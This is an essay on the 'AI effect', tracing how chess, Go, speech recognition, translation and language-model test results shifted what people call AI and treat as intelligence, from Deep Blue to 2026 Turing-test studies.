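IBM denied that Deep Blue used AI. In *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* (1997), Richard Korf, a computer scientist at UCLA, reported that IBM had included that question on its web pages for the 1997 match and answered it "no". Korf replied that if any technique deserves the name, it is alpha-beta search with an evaluation function, which AI researchers had developed largely to play chess. He thought IBM was avoiding a name that had lost its appeal, partly because researchers had promised a chess champion within ten years almost continuously since about 1960. Korf wrote about the match as a future event, so Deep Blue's victory did not cause this label shift.

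### The proxy argument

Seirawan still treated chess as a measure of broader ability when he discussed Deep Blue's victory. He called it "the sternest test of our mental faculties" and listed concentration, planning, logic and pattern recognition among the abilities it requires. A few lines earlier, he had written that computers are "really quite dumb". Both statements can be true if chess tests those faculties in people but not in computers.

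One can make this more exact with probabilities. How strongly chess skill suggests broad ability depends on the ratio

P(chess skill | broad ability) ÷ P(chess skill | no broad ability).

If chess skill is 100 times as likely in a player with broad ability as in one without it, learning that a player is skilled multiplies the odds that the player has broad ability by 100. Hofstadter's speculation implied that no player without broad ability could be good enough to beat anyone, so a win at that level would be conclusive. Deep Blue had the skill without the broad ability, so a machine clearly could reach that level without it. For people, chess skill remained as strong a sign of broad ability as before, because nobody can examine 100 million positions a second. Someone could therefore still admire Kasparov's mind for his chess without having to admire Deep Blue's.

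This argument requires evidence that Deep Blue lacked broad ability, independent of the fact that it was a machine. There was plenty of such evidence. Davis, writing after the 1996 match, pointed out that the program could not answer "What is checkmate?" or say whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Anyone could have checked this without knowing how the program chose its moves. People were therefore justified in no longer treating a chess victory as a sign of general intelligence.

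Davis also argued, less successfully, that Kasparov's victory in 1996 showed Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had stepped back from the game, worked out where the program was weak and exploited it. Fifteen months later Kasparov lost the rematch despite that advantage. Davis had said in advance that his point would survive a better program, since a player who can think abstractly can also adapt outside chess. That may be true, but then no chess result could have counted against his argument.

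The proxy argument shows that a program can beat a champion without general intelligence, but not that chess takes no intelligence at all. McDermott's "little bit" fits the evidence better than "none". A similar distinction between skill at a task and general ability is central to François Chollet's later account of intelligence.

Some people also rejected chess as a test of intelligence for reasons unrelated to Deep Blue. *Blues for Deep Blue* reports Selmer Bringsjord's view that chess can in theory be reduced to mathematical operations, and that the true test of computer intelligence is the ability to create, for example by writing fiction. Researchers already knew that chess was reducible in this sense. Shannon had explained in 1950 how a machine could play perfectly by calculating every line to the end, given impossible amounts of time, so if reducibility disqualifies chess, it did so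 before Deep Blue existed.

Bringsjord's criterion also had a precedent, since Jefferson had asked in 1949 for a machine that could write a sonnet. But a critic who had accepted chess as a test of intelligence until 1997 needed a better reason for dropping it, such as the program's narrowness.

People may have chosen chess as a proxy for intelligence because they find it hard. Jaron Lanier observed in *Why the Deep Blues?* that chess fascinates us because we are bad at it. Understanding sentences seems much harder than chess from a computer scientist's point of view, but people find it too easy to hold tournaments in it. Simon and Munakata placed chess against grandmasters near the top of the "moderately difficult" problems for machines, below the "very difficult" ones, and noted that computers were still far behind people in complex everyday environments.

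This suggests that a harder game would not be a much better proxy. Many researchers looked for one anyway. AAAI's *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997) lists a paper from that year's workshop on the match titled "Chess Isn't Tough Enough".

### Why Go was the harder test

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board with 361 points, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. McCarthy explained in June 1997 why the methods that had worked for chess would fail at Go. A chess player has about 40 moves to choose from, while a Go player may have up to 361. To look ahead two moves by each player, a program would have to consider about 2.6 million sequences in chess and about 17 billion from an empty Go board.

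It is also difficult to judge who is winning in Go. A chess program can get a rough idea by counting the pieces, but Go stones are all alike, and the value of each depends on other stones, sometimes on the far side of the board. Nobody had managed to write a good evaluation function by hand.

McCarthy thought a strong Go program would have to ignore most moves without examining them, as people do. He also thought it "absolutely necessary" to divide the board into regions, which nobody knew how to make computers do effectively. He named Go only after a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but that was nineteen years before one beat a top Go player, and he gave technical reasons that later programmers could check.

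He did not say that winning at Go would show intelligence, but others came closer to saying so. Krašovec (2025) reports in *The AI effect today* that shortly before 2016 computer scientists still expected a victory to take at least another decade, and that people thought a winning program would need something like artistic intuition.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google owned, built AlphaGo around two neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets these numbers by trial and error, so programmers don't choose them by hand.

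The first, the policy network, suggested moves. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players until it could predict the next move more than half the time. The company then had versions of the network play one another, and adjusted it toward the moves that led to wins.

The second, the value network, estimated the chance of winning from a given position. It did the job of Shannon's evaluation function, but it was learned instead of written by hand. DeepMind trained it on another 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself, by comparing its estimates with the results of those games.

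During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks with a search. It explored one line of play at a time, starting from the current position. At each step it picked the move with the highest total of two numbers. One was the average result of the lines it had already explored through that move. The other was a bonus proportional to

P ÷ (1 + N),

where P was the probability that the policy network gave the move and N was the number of times the search had already tried it. A promising move that the search had not yet tried therefore got a large bonus, which shrank as the search explored it. When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game from there to the end. It used this average to update the moves that led to the position. When time ran out, it played the move it had tried most often.

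AlphaGo's policy network steered the search away from most of the possible moves, as McCarthy had said a Go program must. He had also said that such a program must divide the board into regions. DeepMind did not program AlphaGo to do this, although the networks may have learned to do something similar in training.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, 4–1 in Seoul. Lee won the fourth game.

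### Whether AlphaGo won by brute force

The brute-force criticism fits AlphaGo less well than Deep Blue. DeepMind reported that in an earlier match against the European champion, Fan Hui, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. Most of its strength came from judging positions well, which it did without evaluation rules written by people.

AlphaGo also answered an objection dating from the start of computer chess, that the machines did not learn. Shannon had said the "chief weakness" of his chess machine was that it would not learn from its mistakes, and Davis had complained that Deep Blue had no capacity for learning. AlphaGo learned from millions of games, though it did so before the match and not between games.

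A critic can reply that the brute force had only moved from the match to the training. A person who played ten games of Go every day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000 games, while the value network alone learned from 30 million. This is a fair criticism of AlphaGo's efficiency, and it shows that AlphaGo did not learn as people do. But it differs from the complaint that Deep Blue used enormous calculation to make up for weak judgment, because AlphaGo used enormous calculation to acquire good judgment.

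DeepMind's next programs weakened the complaint further. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned by playing only against itself, and it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Late that year, DeepMind applied the same approach to chess. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, while examining tens of thousands of positions a second to Stockfish's tens of millions. McCarthy had wanted chess programs that examined fewer positions and judged them better. AlphaZero did this, although its training took a great deal of computing.

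Kasparov responded warmly to AlphaZero in an editorial that called chess "a *Drosophila* of reasoning." He wrote that chess was still a laboratory for studying thought, even though machines dominated the game. Eight years earlier he had compared Deep Blue to an alarm clock, but the two judgments are consistent because the programs worked so differently.

### Krašovec on denials of AlphaGo's intelligence

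Primož Krašovec, of the University of Ljubljana, argues that people denied AlphaGo's intelligence because they cannot separate intelligence from awareness. He starts from the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's theory that awareness is a simplified model the brain builds of its own attention. Because people experience their own intelligence only through this model, they find it hard to imagine intelligence without awareness.

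People also readily treat objects as aware. At a puppet show, they respond as if the puppets had feelings, while knowing that the puppets have none. Krašovec argues that people could safely treat simple programs such as ELIZA the same way because nobody needed to take them seriously. In his view, a truly intelligent machine creates a contradiction, because people feel that an intelligent machine must be aware but are sure that it is not. They resolve this by denying that it is intelligent. He uses this account to explain both the ELIZA effect and the AI effect, and predicts that denials become more common as machines improve.

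His evidence is a change in how people described Go. Before 2016 it required creative intuition, and afterwards it was "just a game". He quotes four critical works from the years after the match:

| Work | What it says, according to Krašovec | What the objection rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Broussard (2018) | AlphaGo is not intelligent because it has no consciousness | Awareness |
| Gray and Suri (2019) | Go has fixed rules and a closed environment, and life is more complicated | Narrowness |
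| Crawford (2021) | AlphaGo's surprising moves come from "statistical analysis at scale" | Method |
| Bridle (2023) | Go is a narrow domain of puzzles, unlike imagination and creativity | Narrowness |

Krašovec is right about Meredith Broussard's argument as he reports it. A machine's lack of consciousness implies a lack of intelligence only if intelligence requires consciousness, and that is the point in dispute. He also has a good answer to Kate Crawford. Lee's brain was firing billions of neurons during the match, he writes, and nobody would conclude that Lee's play was "just neurochemical activity".

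The rest of Krašovec's case is weaker. Only one of the four objections mentions awareness. Gray and Suri argue that skill in a closed game is little evidence of an ability to cope with the world. McDermott, who rejected the argument from method, made the same point about Deep Blue. Krašovec replies that Gray and Suri leave out the features of Go that made it seem to require special intelligence, such as its complexity. That is a fair criticism of their tone, but a game can be very complex and still be closed, and AlphaGo's skill at it could still be narrow. Krašovec could say that an unconscious discomfort about awareness lies behind all four objections, but then it would be hard to say what evidence could count against his theory.

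The critics who spoke after 2016 are also not the people who had said that Go required intuition, and Krašovec does not show that any of them changed position. His evidence does not quite support his claim that before 2016 people thought a computer victory impossible, because the computer scientists who expected it to take at least another decade evidently thought it possible.

Deep Blue is the hardest case for Krašovec's theory. He defines intelligence as the ability to make autonomous decisions that suit what one senses of the environment. This excludes programs that apply preset rules, as Deep Blue largely did. On his account, people should have been as comfortable playing along with it as with a puppet. Yet in 1997 commentators rushed to deny that it was intelligent, some with the same arguments that were later used about AlphaGo. Krašovec could answer that people reacted to how intelligent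 Deep Blue seemed, not to how intelligent it was. That would save his theory, but he would have to give up the claim that real machine intelligence triggers the denials.

Turing and Tesler gave a simpler explanation for some denials, which is that people like to think humans are special. The Deep Blue match challenged that belief, and according to *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, "humanity's self-image as uniquely or supremely intelligent" was apparently at stake. This motive would apply equally to a chess program and a neural network, and it requires no theory of awareness. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to find out whether people who tie intelligence closely to awareness are also the quickest to dismiss a machine's success. Experiments that AlphaGo prompted have since begun to measure such reactions directly.

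### Did the standard move?

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone say beforehand that a win would show intelligence? | Yes. Hofstadter tied beating anyone to general intelligence. | Less clearly. People said that a win would take something like intuition. |
| Did the same person change position? | Kasparov did. | Krašovec names nobody who did. |
| Did something learned about the machine justify the change? | Yes. Deep Blue could do almost nothing except play chess. | Only in part. AlphaGo was also narrow, but chess had already shown that a narrow program could win. |

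For chess, the accusation of moving the standard is weak against people who cited the program's narrowness, but stronger against those who cited only its use of brute force. Shannon had already used the phrase "brute force" about his own design in 1950, and had warned against designing a chess program "in our own image".

Whether people changed their standard for machine intelligence after AlphaGo depends on which claim they were defending. Someone who had learned from Deep Blue that winning a game does not require general intelligence had no reason to treat AlphaGo as generally intelligent in 2016, and could call it narrow without changing their standard.

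AlphaGo's win did, however, bear on the claim about intuition. In 2016, anyone who had said that only intuition could guide a player through so many possible moves had to accept either that AlphaGo's networks had something that served as intuition in Go or that Go had never needed intuition. Shannon had predicted a similar choice for chess. The first answer seems better. Go players use the word "intuition" for a quick judgment about which moves look promising, based on long experience and hard to put into words, and the policy network supplied judgments of that kind. Someone can accept this and still deny that AlphaGo was aware of anything, or that it could have done anything other than play Go.

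## Speech recognition, translation and the name "AI", 1980 to 2022

Chess and Go programs were mostly demonstrations, but AI researchers also worked on problems that businesses would pay to solve, such as reading checks, taking dictation and translating documents. When a technique for one of these problems worked, people often stopped calling it AI.

This kind of label shift can happen in two ways. In absorption, the field that uses a tool adopts it and names it after its job, so a bank calls its tool a check reader rather than an AI. In avoidance, people continue the same work but drop the name "AI" because it puts off investors, funders or customers. Absorption can happen whenever a technique works, while avoidance happens only when the name has a bad reputation and can also affect techniques that never worked well.

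| Technology | What people called it as a research problem | What they called it once it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | AI, knowledge engineering | Business rules, business logic |
| Text recognition | Pattern recognition, neural networks, sometimes AI | Check reading, character recognition |
| Speech recognition | AI in a US military research program, but not at IBM | Dictation software, speech-to-text |
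| Machine translation | Machine translation, sometimes as a branch of AI | Machine translation |

### Expert systems and business rules

An expert system is a program with a store of facts, if-then rules that programmers get from human experts, and a way to enter the details of a case. Stanford researchers built one called MYCIN in the 1970s to help doctors choose antibiotics. Under one of its rules, a particular bacterium was a likely cause if a patient had meningitis and serious burns, the infection might be bacterial, and a stained sample showed no organisms.

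Businesses soon wanted expert systems. The computer maker DEC used one called XCON to turn customers' orders into working configurations. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, XCON started with 480 rules, and DEC boasted that it and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. But by 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Other companies also found that software meant to replace experts required them to hire new ones.

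*If It Works, It's Not AI*, an MIT thesis (Phillips, 1999), traced what happened to the companies that sold these systems. In 1986, forecasts of the AI market for 1990 ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion, while actual revenue was around $400 million. Most financiers avoided "artificial intelligence" firms in the early 1990s. The founders of Ascent Technology, which made scheduling software for airlines and airports, found that venture capitalists were still scared of the idea.

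Many of the surviving companies described themselves differently by 1999. Neuron Data, which had sold a tool for building expert systems, now sold "business rules solutions". The Aion Development System, another such tool, had become a "business rule development environment". *Between the Booms*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that people rebranded the basic idea of the expert system as "business logic" during the 1990s.

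Some of the companies that seemed to be avoiding the name "AI" had changed their products as well as their descriptions. IntelliCorp moved away from its main expert-system product and later sold software for running a company's operations. Inference turned to customer-service software based on a newer technique. A new name for a new product is not a label shift, so Phillips's list of renamed companies overstates how often only the name changed.

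Good evidence of absorption also exists from before the market collapsed. At an MIT meeting in 1983, the investment banker William Janeway said that the parts of AI worth financing might be those that "by definition no longer are Artificial Intelligence". According to O'Toole's list of sayings, the AI researchers Roger Schank and Larry Hunter remarked in April 1985 that an AI idea turned into a useful system is "in some sense" not AI anymore. Investors were putting large sums into AI at the time, so a wish to avoid a disgraced name can't explain either remark.

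Phillips gives a commercial reason for absorption. Customers wanted their problems solved quickly and cheaply, and did not care how. Expert-system companies spent their sales meetings comparing technical methods of reasoning when they should have discussed the customer's problem. A company that learned this would have stopped advertising AI even if the name had still been fashionable.

In 1997, Patrick Winston announced in *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence* that "AI is back", citing products from Microsoft, General Electric and Disney that contained AI. Winston had directed MIT's AI laboratory, co-founded Ascent and supervised Phillips's thesis, so he had reasons to be optimistic. But his examples fit Phillips's conclusion that AI had become a tool in other industries rather than an industry of its own.

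### The AI winters

An "AI winter" is a period when funding for AI falls sharply after researchers promise too much. Bender describes two reports that led to cuts, the ALPAC report on machine translation in the United States (1966) and the Lighthill report on AI in Britain (1973). Phillips writes that British AI took ten years to recover from the Lighthill report.

An article in Communications of the ACM argues that there was no AI winter in the 1970s, because the research community grew steadily throughout the decade. Both accounts may be right, since funders can close particular laboratories while a field grows elsewhere. Historians disagree much less about the collapse of the late 1980s.

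Drew McDermott, who later defended Deep Blue's methods, described that collapse in advance at a 1984 conference panel on "The Dark Ages of AI". In his worst case, a large military program failed, start-ups folded and funding disappeared. Then, he said, "Everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else." He called this scenario unlikely, but much of it happened within about five years.

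In Google's database of digitized books, artificial intelligence was mentioned less than a third as often by 2010 as at its peak in the 1980s. The drop could mean that people renamed their work, gave it up or wrote about it less. Professors still valued the name after investors no longer did. In 1991, after the collapse had begun, two professional societies made AI and robotics one of ten subjects that every computer science student should study.

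### Text recognition and neural networks

Text recognition became practical through neural networks, which had already lost the name "AI" for a different reason.

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, listed "neuron nets" among its topics. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the Mark I Perceptron, an early neural network that learned to recognize images. But in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with a single layer of weights could recognize only a limited range of patterns. By the 1980s, the main AI textbooks ignored neural networks or dismissed them in a sentence or two.

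A group with a rival approach, based on symbols and rules, had come to dominate the leading departments. It wrote the textbooks and defined AI to exclude neural networks. Neither absorption nor avoidance explains this exclusion, because neural networks had not yet succeeded and their supporters did not choose to leave.

Bell Labs began training neural networks to read handwritten digits in the mid-1980s, using data from the US Postal Service, which wanted to read ZIP codes automatically. In 1996 NCR built the technology into commercial machines for reading checks. Banks bought these machines as check readers, an example of absorption. Researchers and companies tended to promote neural networks as "machine learning" or, later, "deep learning". Communications of the ACM attributes this partly to the stigma AI had carried since the AI winter, and partly to neural network specialists feeling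 more comfortable outside organizations dominated by the rival approach.

Reading did serve as a criterion in one setting, the CAPTCHA. A CAPTCHA, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart", is a puzzle, often a distorted word, that a website uses to keep out automated programs. Google also used people's answers to train text-recognition systems, as Bender notes, and this helped machines learn to pass the same test.

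### Speech recognition at ARPA and IBM

In 1971 the US military research agency ARPA began a speech understanding project. Its systems were supposed to recognize questions such as "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?" Most of the teams relied on rules written by hand and on comparing sounds with stored templates.

IBM started its own group in 1972. According to Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, the company feared that its customers would eventually have all the computing power they needed, and someone suggested that speech recognition would use up plenty. Frederick Jelinek, who soon took charge, had trained in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. His group treated speech as a message that noise had garbled. Given the sounds A, the computer looked for the words W that made

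P(A | W) × P(W)

as large as possible. P(A | W) is the probability that someone saying those words would produce those sounds, and P(W) is the probability that anyone would say those words at all.

For example, "ice cream" and "I scream" sound almost the same. Suppose the sounds fit "I scream" slightly better, with a probability of 0.6 against 0.5, but English speakers are 1,000 times as likely to say "ice cream" after "a bowl of". The second factor outweighs the first, so the computer writes "ice cream".

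The group estimated P(W) by counting three-word sequences in a large body of text. If "a bowl" appeared 200 times and "a bowl of" 150 times, the program gave "of" a probability of 0.75 after "a bowl". A sequence that never appeared would get a probability of zero, and the program could never recognize it, so the group mixed in the frequencies of shorter sequences. By 1984 its system could transcribe sentences from a vocabulary of 5,000 words in roughly real time, if the speaker paused between words and had first trained the system on their voice.

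Many AI researchers had expected that a program would need knowledge of the world to handle language. In 1977 the computational linguist Yorick Wilks discussed the sentences "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". A person understands the difference because they know that fruit flies exist and time flies don't. IBM's program had only word counts and sound patterns, but it could transcribe speech. This was a good reason to stop treating transcription as proof of understanding, and would justify a criterion shift.

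Whether speech recognition was called AI depended on who funded it. ARPA classified its speech project as AI, but IBM did not think of Jelinek's group as doing AI. James and Janet Baker, two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, built what Jelinek considered the best system in the ARPA project. It used the same kind of statistical model as IBM's, and IBM later hired them. Their work then lost the AI label, though their basic approach had not changed and neither success nor disgrace played a part.

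By the end of the 1990s, people could buy software that transcribed continuous speech on an ordinary computer. They tended to name it after the task, as Hawley says they do with "facial recognition". Jelinek says that his group also invented the term "language model" for its estimate of P(W). Large language models are now the best-known form of AI, though their name comes from a group that did not use the label "AI".

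### Machine translation

Machine translation lost much of its US funding after the ALPAC report but kept its name. Researchers had been working on it before anyone proposed the term "artificial intelligence", so they did not need another field's name for it.

IBM began building a statistical translation system in 1988, reusing the idea that had worked for speech. To translate a French sentence, the computer treated it as a garbled English sentence and looked for the English sentence most likely to have produced it. It learned the probabilities from the records of Canada's parliament, which appear in both languages.

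Ney (2012), in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, says that IBM built this system "in opposition to linguistics and artificial intelligence". The linguist Noam Chomsky had written in 1969 that the probability of a sentence was an "entirely useless" notion, and Ney says most experts in AI and language processing agreed. IBM's researchers therefore had an intellectual reason to stay away from AI, regardless of its reputation with investors.

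In 2016 Google began moving its translation service from statistical methods to neural networks. It named the new system Google Neural Machine Translation, after the task and the method. People have since come to apply the name "AI" to older technologies as well. In her list of technologies that people now call AI, Bender uses the IBM group's 1993 paper as her example of machine translation. Her example of automatic transcription dates from 1952, three years before the Dartmouth proposal.

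None of this shows whether people think translation takes intelligence. One of Bender's examples is more useful for that question. To translate "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence" into French, a translator has to know who "they" refers to in order to choose the right pronoun. If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" probably refers to the protestors instead. Someone might think translating such sentences correctly takes understanding, or that word statistics are enough, and could hold either view whatever they called the program.

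### How the label came back

The name "artificial intelligence" was partly promotional from the beginning. *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* (Artzi, 2025) quotes histories of the Dartmouth workshop in which participants debated alternatives such as "cybernetics", "automata studies" and "complex information processing". John McCarthy had recently edited a book with Claude Shannon, who insisted on the sober title *Automata Studies*, and most of the papers it attracted were narrowly mathematical. McCarthy wanted a name that would attract the broader work he cared about.

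In 2011 the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine learning specialists to join its program committee, and few were interested. The next year a neural network called AlexNet beat its competitors by a wide margin in an image-recognition contest. Investors rushed into machine learning, and over the following decade people increasingly called it AI. Artzi, citing the historian Stephanie Dick, says the name spread because funding programs and publicity imposed it from outside, not because machine learning researchers willingly adopted it.

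The commercial value of the name "AI" could change quickly, as IBM's descriptions of its own programs show. In 1997 IBM denied that Deep Blue used AI. In 2011 it presented Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* by finding phrases statistically similar to the clues, as an example of AI. Both programs could reasonably count as AI under most definitions, but IBM needed to sell the idea of AI to customers only when it presented Watson.

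This reversal counts against the forecast in AI100's 2016 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, that AI would go on "losing claim to its acquisitions". Since then, companies have applied the name more widely, including to speech and translation software that for years was not called AI. Software that has lost the name evidently regains it when "AI" becomes more valuable than the name that replaced it.

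Bender cites estimates that global corporate investment in AI reached $252.3 billion in 2024, and that AI companies received 64 percent of the money invested in US start-ups in the first half of 2025. A company with an ordinary product therefore had a strong incentive to describe it as AI.

Some companies used the name "AI" misleadingly. In 2019 the London investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups classed as AI companies and found no evidence in about 40 percent of them that AI was important to the product. Not all of these companies had lied, because in some cases other people had applied the label.

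The evidence of deception is stronger in the case of the shopping app Nate. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines were doing it by hand and the automation rate was effectively zero. A court could rule on these allegations without choosing among the competing legal definitions of AI.

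Bender gives other examples of hidden human work, including self-driving cars that workers operated remotely when needed and an Amazon checkout system that relied on workers in India. Amazon disputed reports about how much those workers did. A system that asks a person for help with hard cases is quite different from one that does nothing by itself. Still, in each case the label made the product seem more automatic than it was.

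False claims of this kind misdescribe what a system does, so they are not label shifts, whereas calling old recommendation software "AI-powered" would be one. Both kinds of claim show that the word "AI" helps to sell things, but we can't infer from either what the company's customers think intelligence is.

### Whether "AI" names anything

Bender argues that "AI" does not name a coherent set of technologies. She starts with the Dartmouth proposal, which already combined programming languages, the theory of computation, neural networks and machines that improve themselves. Today the term covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, recommend films, match faces and write text. She objects that the shared name suggests that one flexible system does all of this, when people built separate systems for separate purposes. The name also lets sellers of other products benefit from how convincing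 chatbots are.

If she is right, the complaint that AI loses its successes needs rewording. A successful program cannot leave a category that never had clear boundaries, and people can only stop finding the name useful.

AI100 suggests that the lack of a precise definition probably helped the field to grow. Researchers followed a rough sense of direction and got on with the work. This is only a partial reply, because it supports the term's usefulness but not its coherence, and a vague name can help a field while misleading its customers.

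A better reply is that a term can name a set of problems instead of a set of technologies. "Medicine" covers vaccines, surgery and talking to patients, which have little in common as techniques but share the aim of treating and preventing illness. "AI", on a definition like Minsky's, might similarly cover attempts to make machines do what takes intelligence in people. Bender accepts that AI is the name of a research field with its own conferences and journals. She objects to defining it by intelligence because intelligence is itself badly defined, and because one has to decide whether a machine must do *something* that only people could do before, or *anything* that people can do. This is a real difficulty, but it only makes the term vague, as many useful terms are.

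Bender's claim that the systems are all separate has also become weaker. A single large language model can now translate, answer questions, write programs and play some chess, though nobody built it specifically for each task. The term "AI" still covers face matching and protein prediction, which generally use specialized systems. So her warning is sound when a salesperson uses a chatbot's abilities to promote unrelated software, but less convincing as a description of chatbots themselves.

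For the AI effect, the changes in what the name "AI" covered matter more than whether the name is coherent. If the label measured what people thought took intelligence, the history of neural networks would imply that people thought recognizing images took intelligence in 1956, did not think so in 1983, and thought so again after 2012. It seems unlikely that anyone's opinion changed that way. Researchers excluded neural networks, a rival approach, from their field, and investors later made the field's name valuable enough that it was applied to neural networks again. Someone who wants to know whether people still think translation takes intelligence should ask them directly, preferably without mentioning AI.

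## Language models and the tests they passed, 2018 to 2026

Language models are a better case for studying the AI effect than dictation software, because people had published claims about what three well-known tests would show, and by late 2026 language models had passed all three. The companies that sold dictation software never claimed that a machine able to take dictation would be intelligent.

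### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test. He thought it would be easy to mark and hard to cheat. A machine reads a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large" and has to say what is too large. People pick the trophy without noticing the ambiguity. If "small" replaces "large", they pick the suitcase.

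Every sentence has a twin of this kind, and the testers choose one of the two at random, so a method that ignores the changed word does no better than chance. A program that always picks the nearer noun gets one twin right and the other wrong. IBM's three-word counts would do no better. Suppose a program uses them to compare the probabilities of the sentence with each noun in place of "it". It predicts "large" or "small" from only the two words before, "is too", so the choice between trophy and suitcase doesn't affect the probability of either word. The program therefore prefers the same noun in both twins and scores 50 percent.

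Levesque also barred pairs that a program could solve by word association. For example, he excluded a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Ernest Davis, who had criticized Deep Blue for its narrowness, wrote most of the collection by hand, at about three pairs an hour.

According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), the test's proponents believed that a system that solved the problems would have a reasonable amount of common sense and could also act intelligently in roughly Turing's sense.

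In 2016 six programs entered the only Winograd schema contest, and the best answered 58 percent of the 60 pronoun questions correctly. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance score on the original collection, 57.1 percent, to 2018. Researchers then tried language models that had learned from huge amounts of text and, unlike IBM's, took the whole sentence into account. With extra training on similar questions, these models scored 72.5 percent in May 2019 and 90.1 percent that November. People score around 95 percent.

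Several people had expected this. In February 2011, Douglas Hofstadter predicted in an email to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no progress on understanding. He had guessed in 1979 that only a generally intelligent program could beat anyone at chess, and Deep Blue had presumably changed his mind. In 2012, Craig Boutilier asked the proponents whether a pass alone would convince them that a system was intelligent. Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student could probably solve the problems, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

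Davis and his colleagues conceded that Hofstadter and the others had been right. They wrote that the test was natural for people and easy to mark but did not measure common sense. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, because people use it to do so.

They had good evidence for this. Other researchers found that simple word patterns could solve 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set, despite Levesque's rule. When another group corrected for such flaws and for loose scoring, the models scored significantly lower. Models that chose the right noun often could not pick the right explanation for it.

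In this case, the same people who had said that passing the test would show common sense withdrew the claim after a machine passed. The revision was justified because they based it on what the machines still could not do.

The 2022 paper by Kocijan and colleagues assessed the systems of 2019. It noted that the study of flaws covered only models specially trained for the task and did not apply to newer models without that training. Current chatbots answer such questions without special training and can explain their answers, which one researcher had proposed as a safeguard in 2013. Showing that today's language models lack common sense therefore requires more recent evidence than the 2022 paper.

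### The three-party Turing test

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) tested Turing's 1950 prediction on current models, keeping his five-minute limit.

Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at once on a split screen, and both tried to convince the judge that they were human. After five minutes the judge had to say which was the person. The judges and human players were 126 students in San Diego and 158 people from a website for paid research participants. Together they played just over 1,000 games.

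The researchers told some models that they were in a Turing test and should convince the judge they were human, and gave them some background such as recent news. They gave other models the same instructions and also told them to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included ELIZA as a control. Judges guessing at random would pick ELIZA as the human half the time.

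In a later experiment with 205 people, each game lasted fifteen minutes, and the players exchanged nearly three times as many messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5.

| Program | Judges who took it for the human, 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | |
| GPT-5 with persona | | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | |
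| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | |

The judges usually spotted ELIZA, which shows they were paying attention. They still picked GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human, over a real person, almost three times out of four. Regular chatbot users were no better at telling the model from the person.

Jones and Bergen required a program to fool judges about half the time. Turing had predicted only that a program would fool them at least 30 percent of the time, and two models did so without a persona. He never called his figure a pass mark, and it would be a poor one, because ELIZA came close to it with 27 percent among the paid participants.

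Kabbach had argued that language models were unlikely to pass, because companies build them to be exceptional and the test rewards ordinary people's mistakes. He acknowledged that someone could train a model to make the right mistakes. The persona did something similar, and the results without it partly support his argument. Judges were also unusually accurate when they took a player's ignorance of something as a sign that the player was human.

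It is debatable whether the persona makes the result a trick. According to Gonçalves, Turing wanted a machine to pick up human fallibility by learning, without special "coaching", and a persona written for the test looks like coaching. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs some instructions, and that slang alone could not make a program seem more human than half of the real people it competes with. The second reply is stronger, but the need for a persona does show that the models could not work out how to seem human on their own, even when told that was the goal.

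Turing imagined questions about sonnets, chess and sums, but only 12 percent of the games in Jones and Bergen's study included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Judges made small talk in 61 percent. Jones and Bergen suggest that people may no longer regard logic and knowledge as signs of being human, now that computers excel at them, which would be a criterion shift. But the 12 percent can't be compared with an earlier figure, because there is no record of how judges in 1950 would have questioned the players.

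Some judges took ELIZA for a human because they did not expect an AI to be so rude. They were comparing the players with their own idea of AI, which changes as people get used to chatbots. The same program could therefore score differently a few years later. This makes the Turing test an awkward standard, since it can change without anyone deciding to change it.

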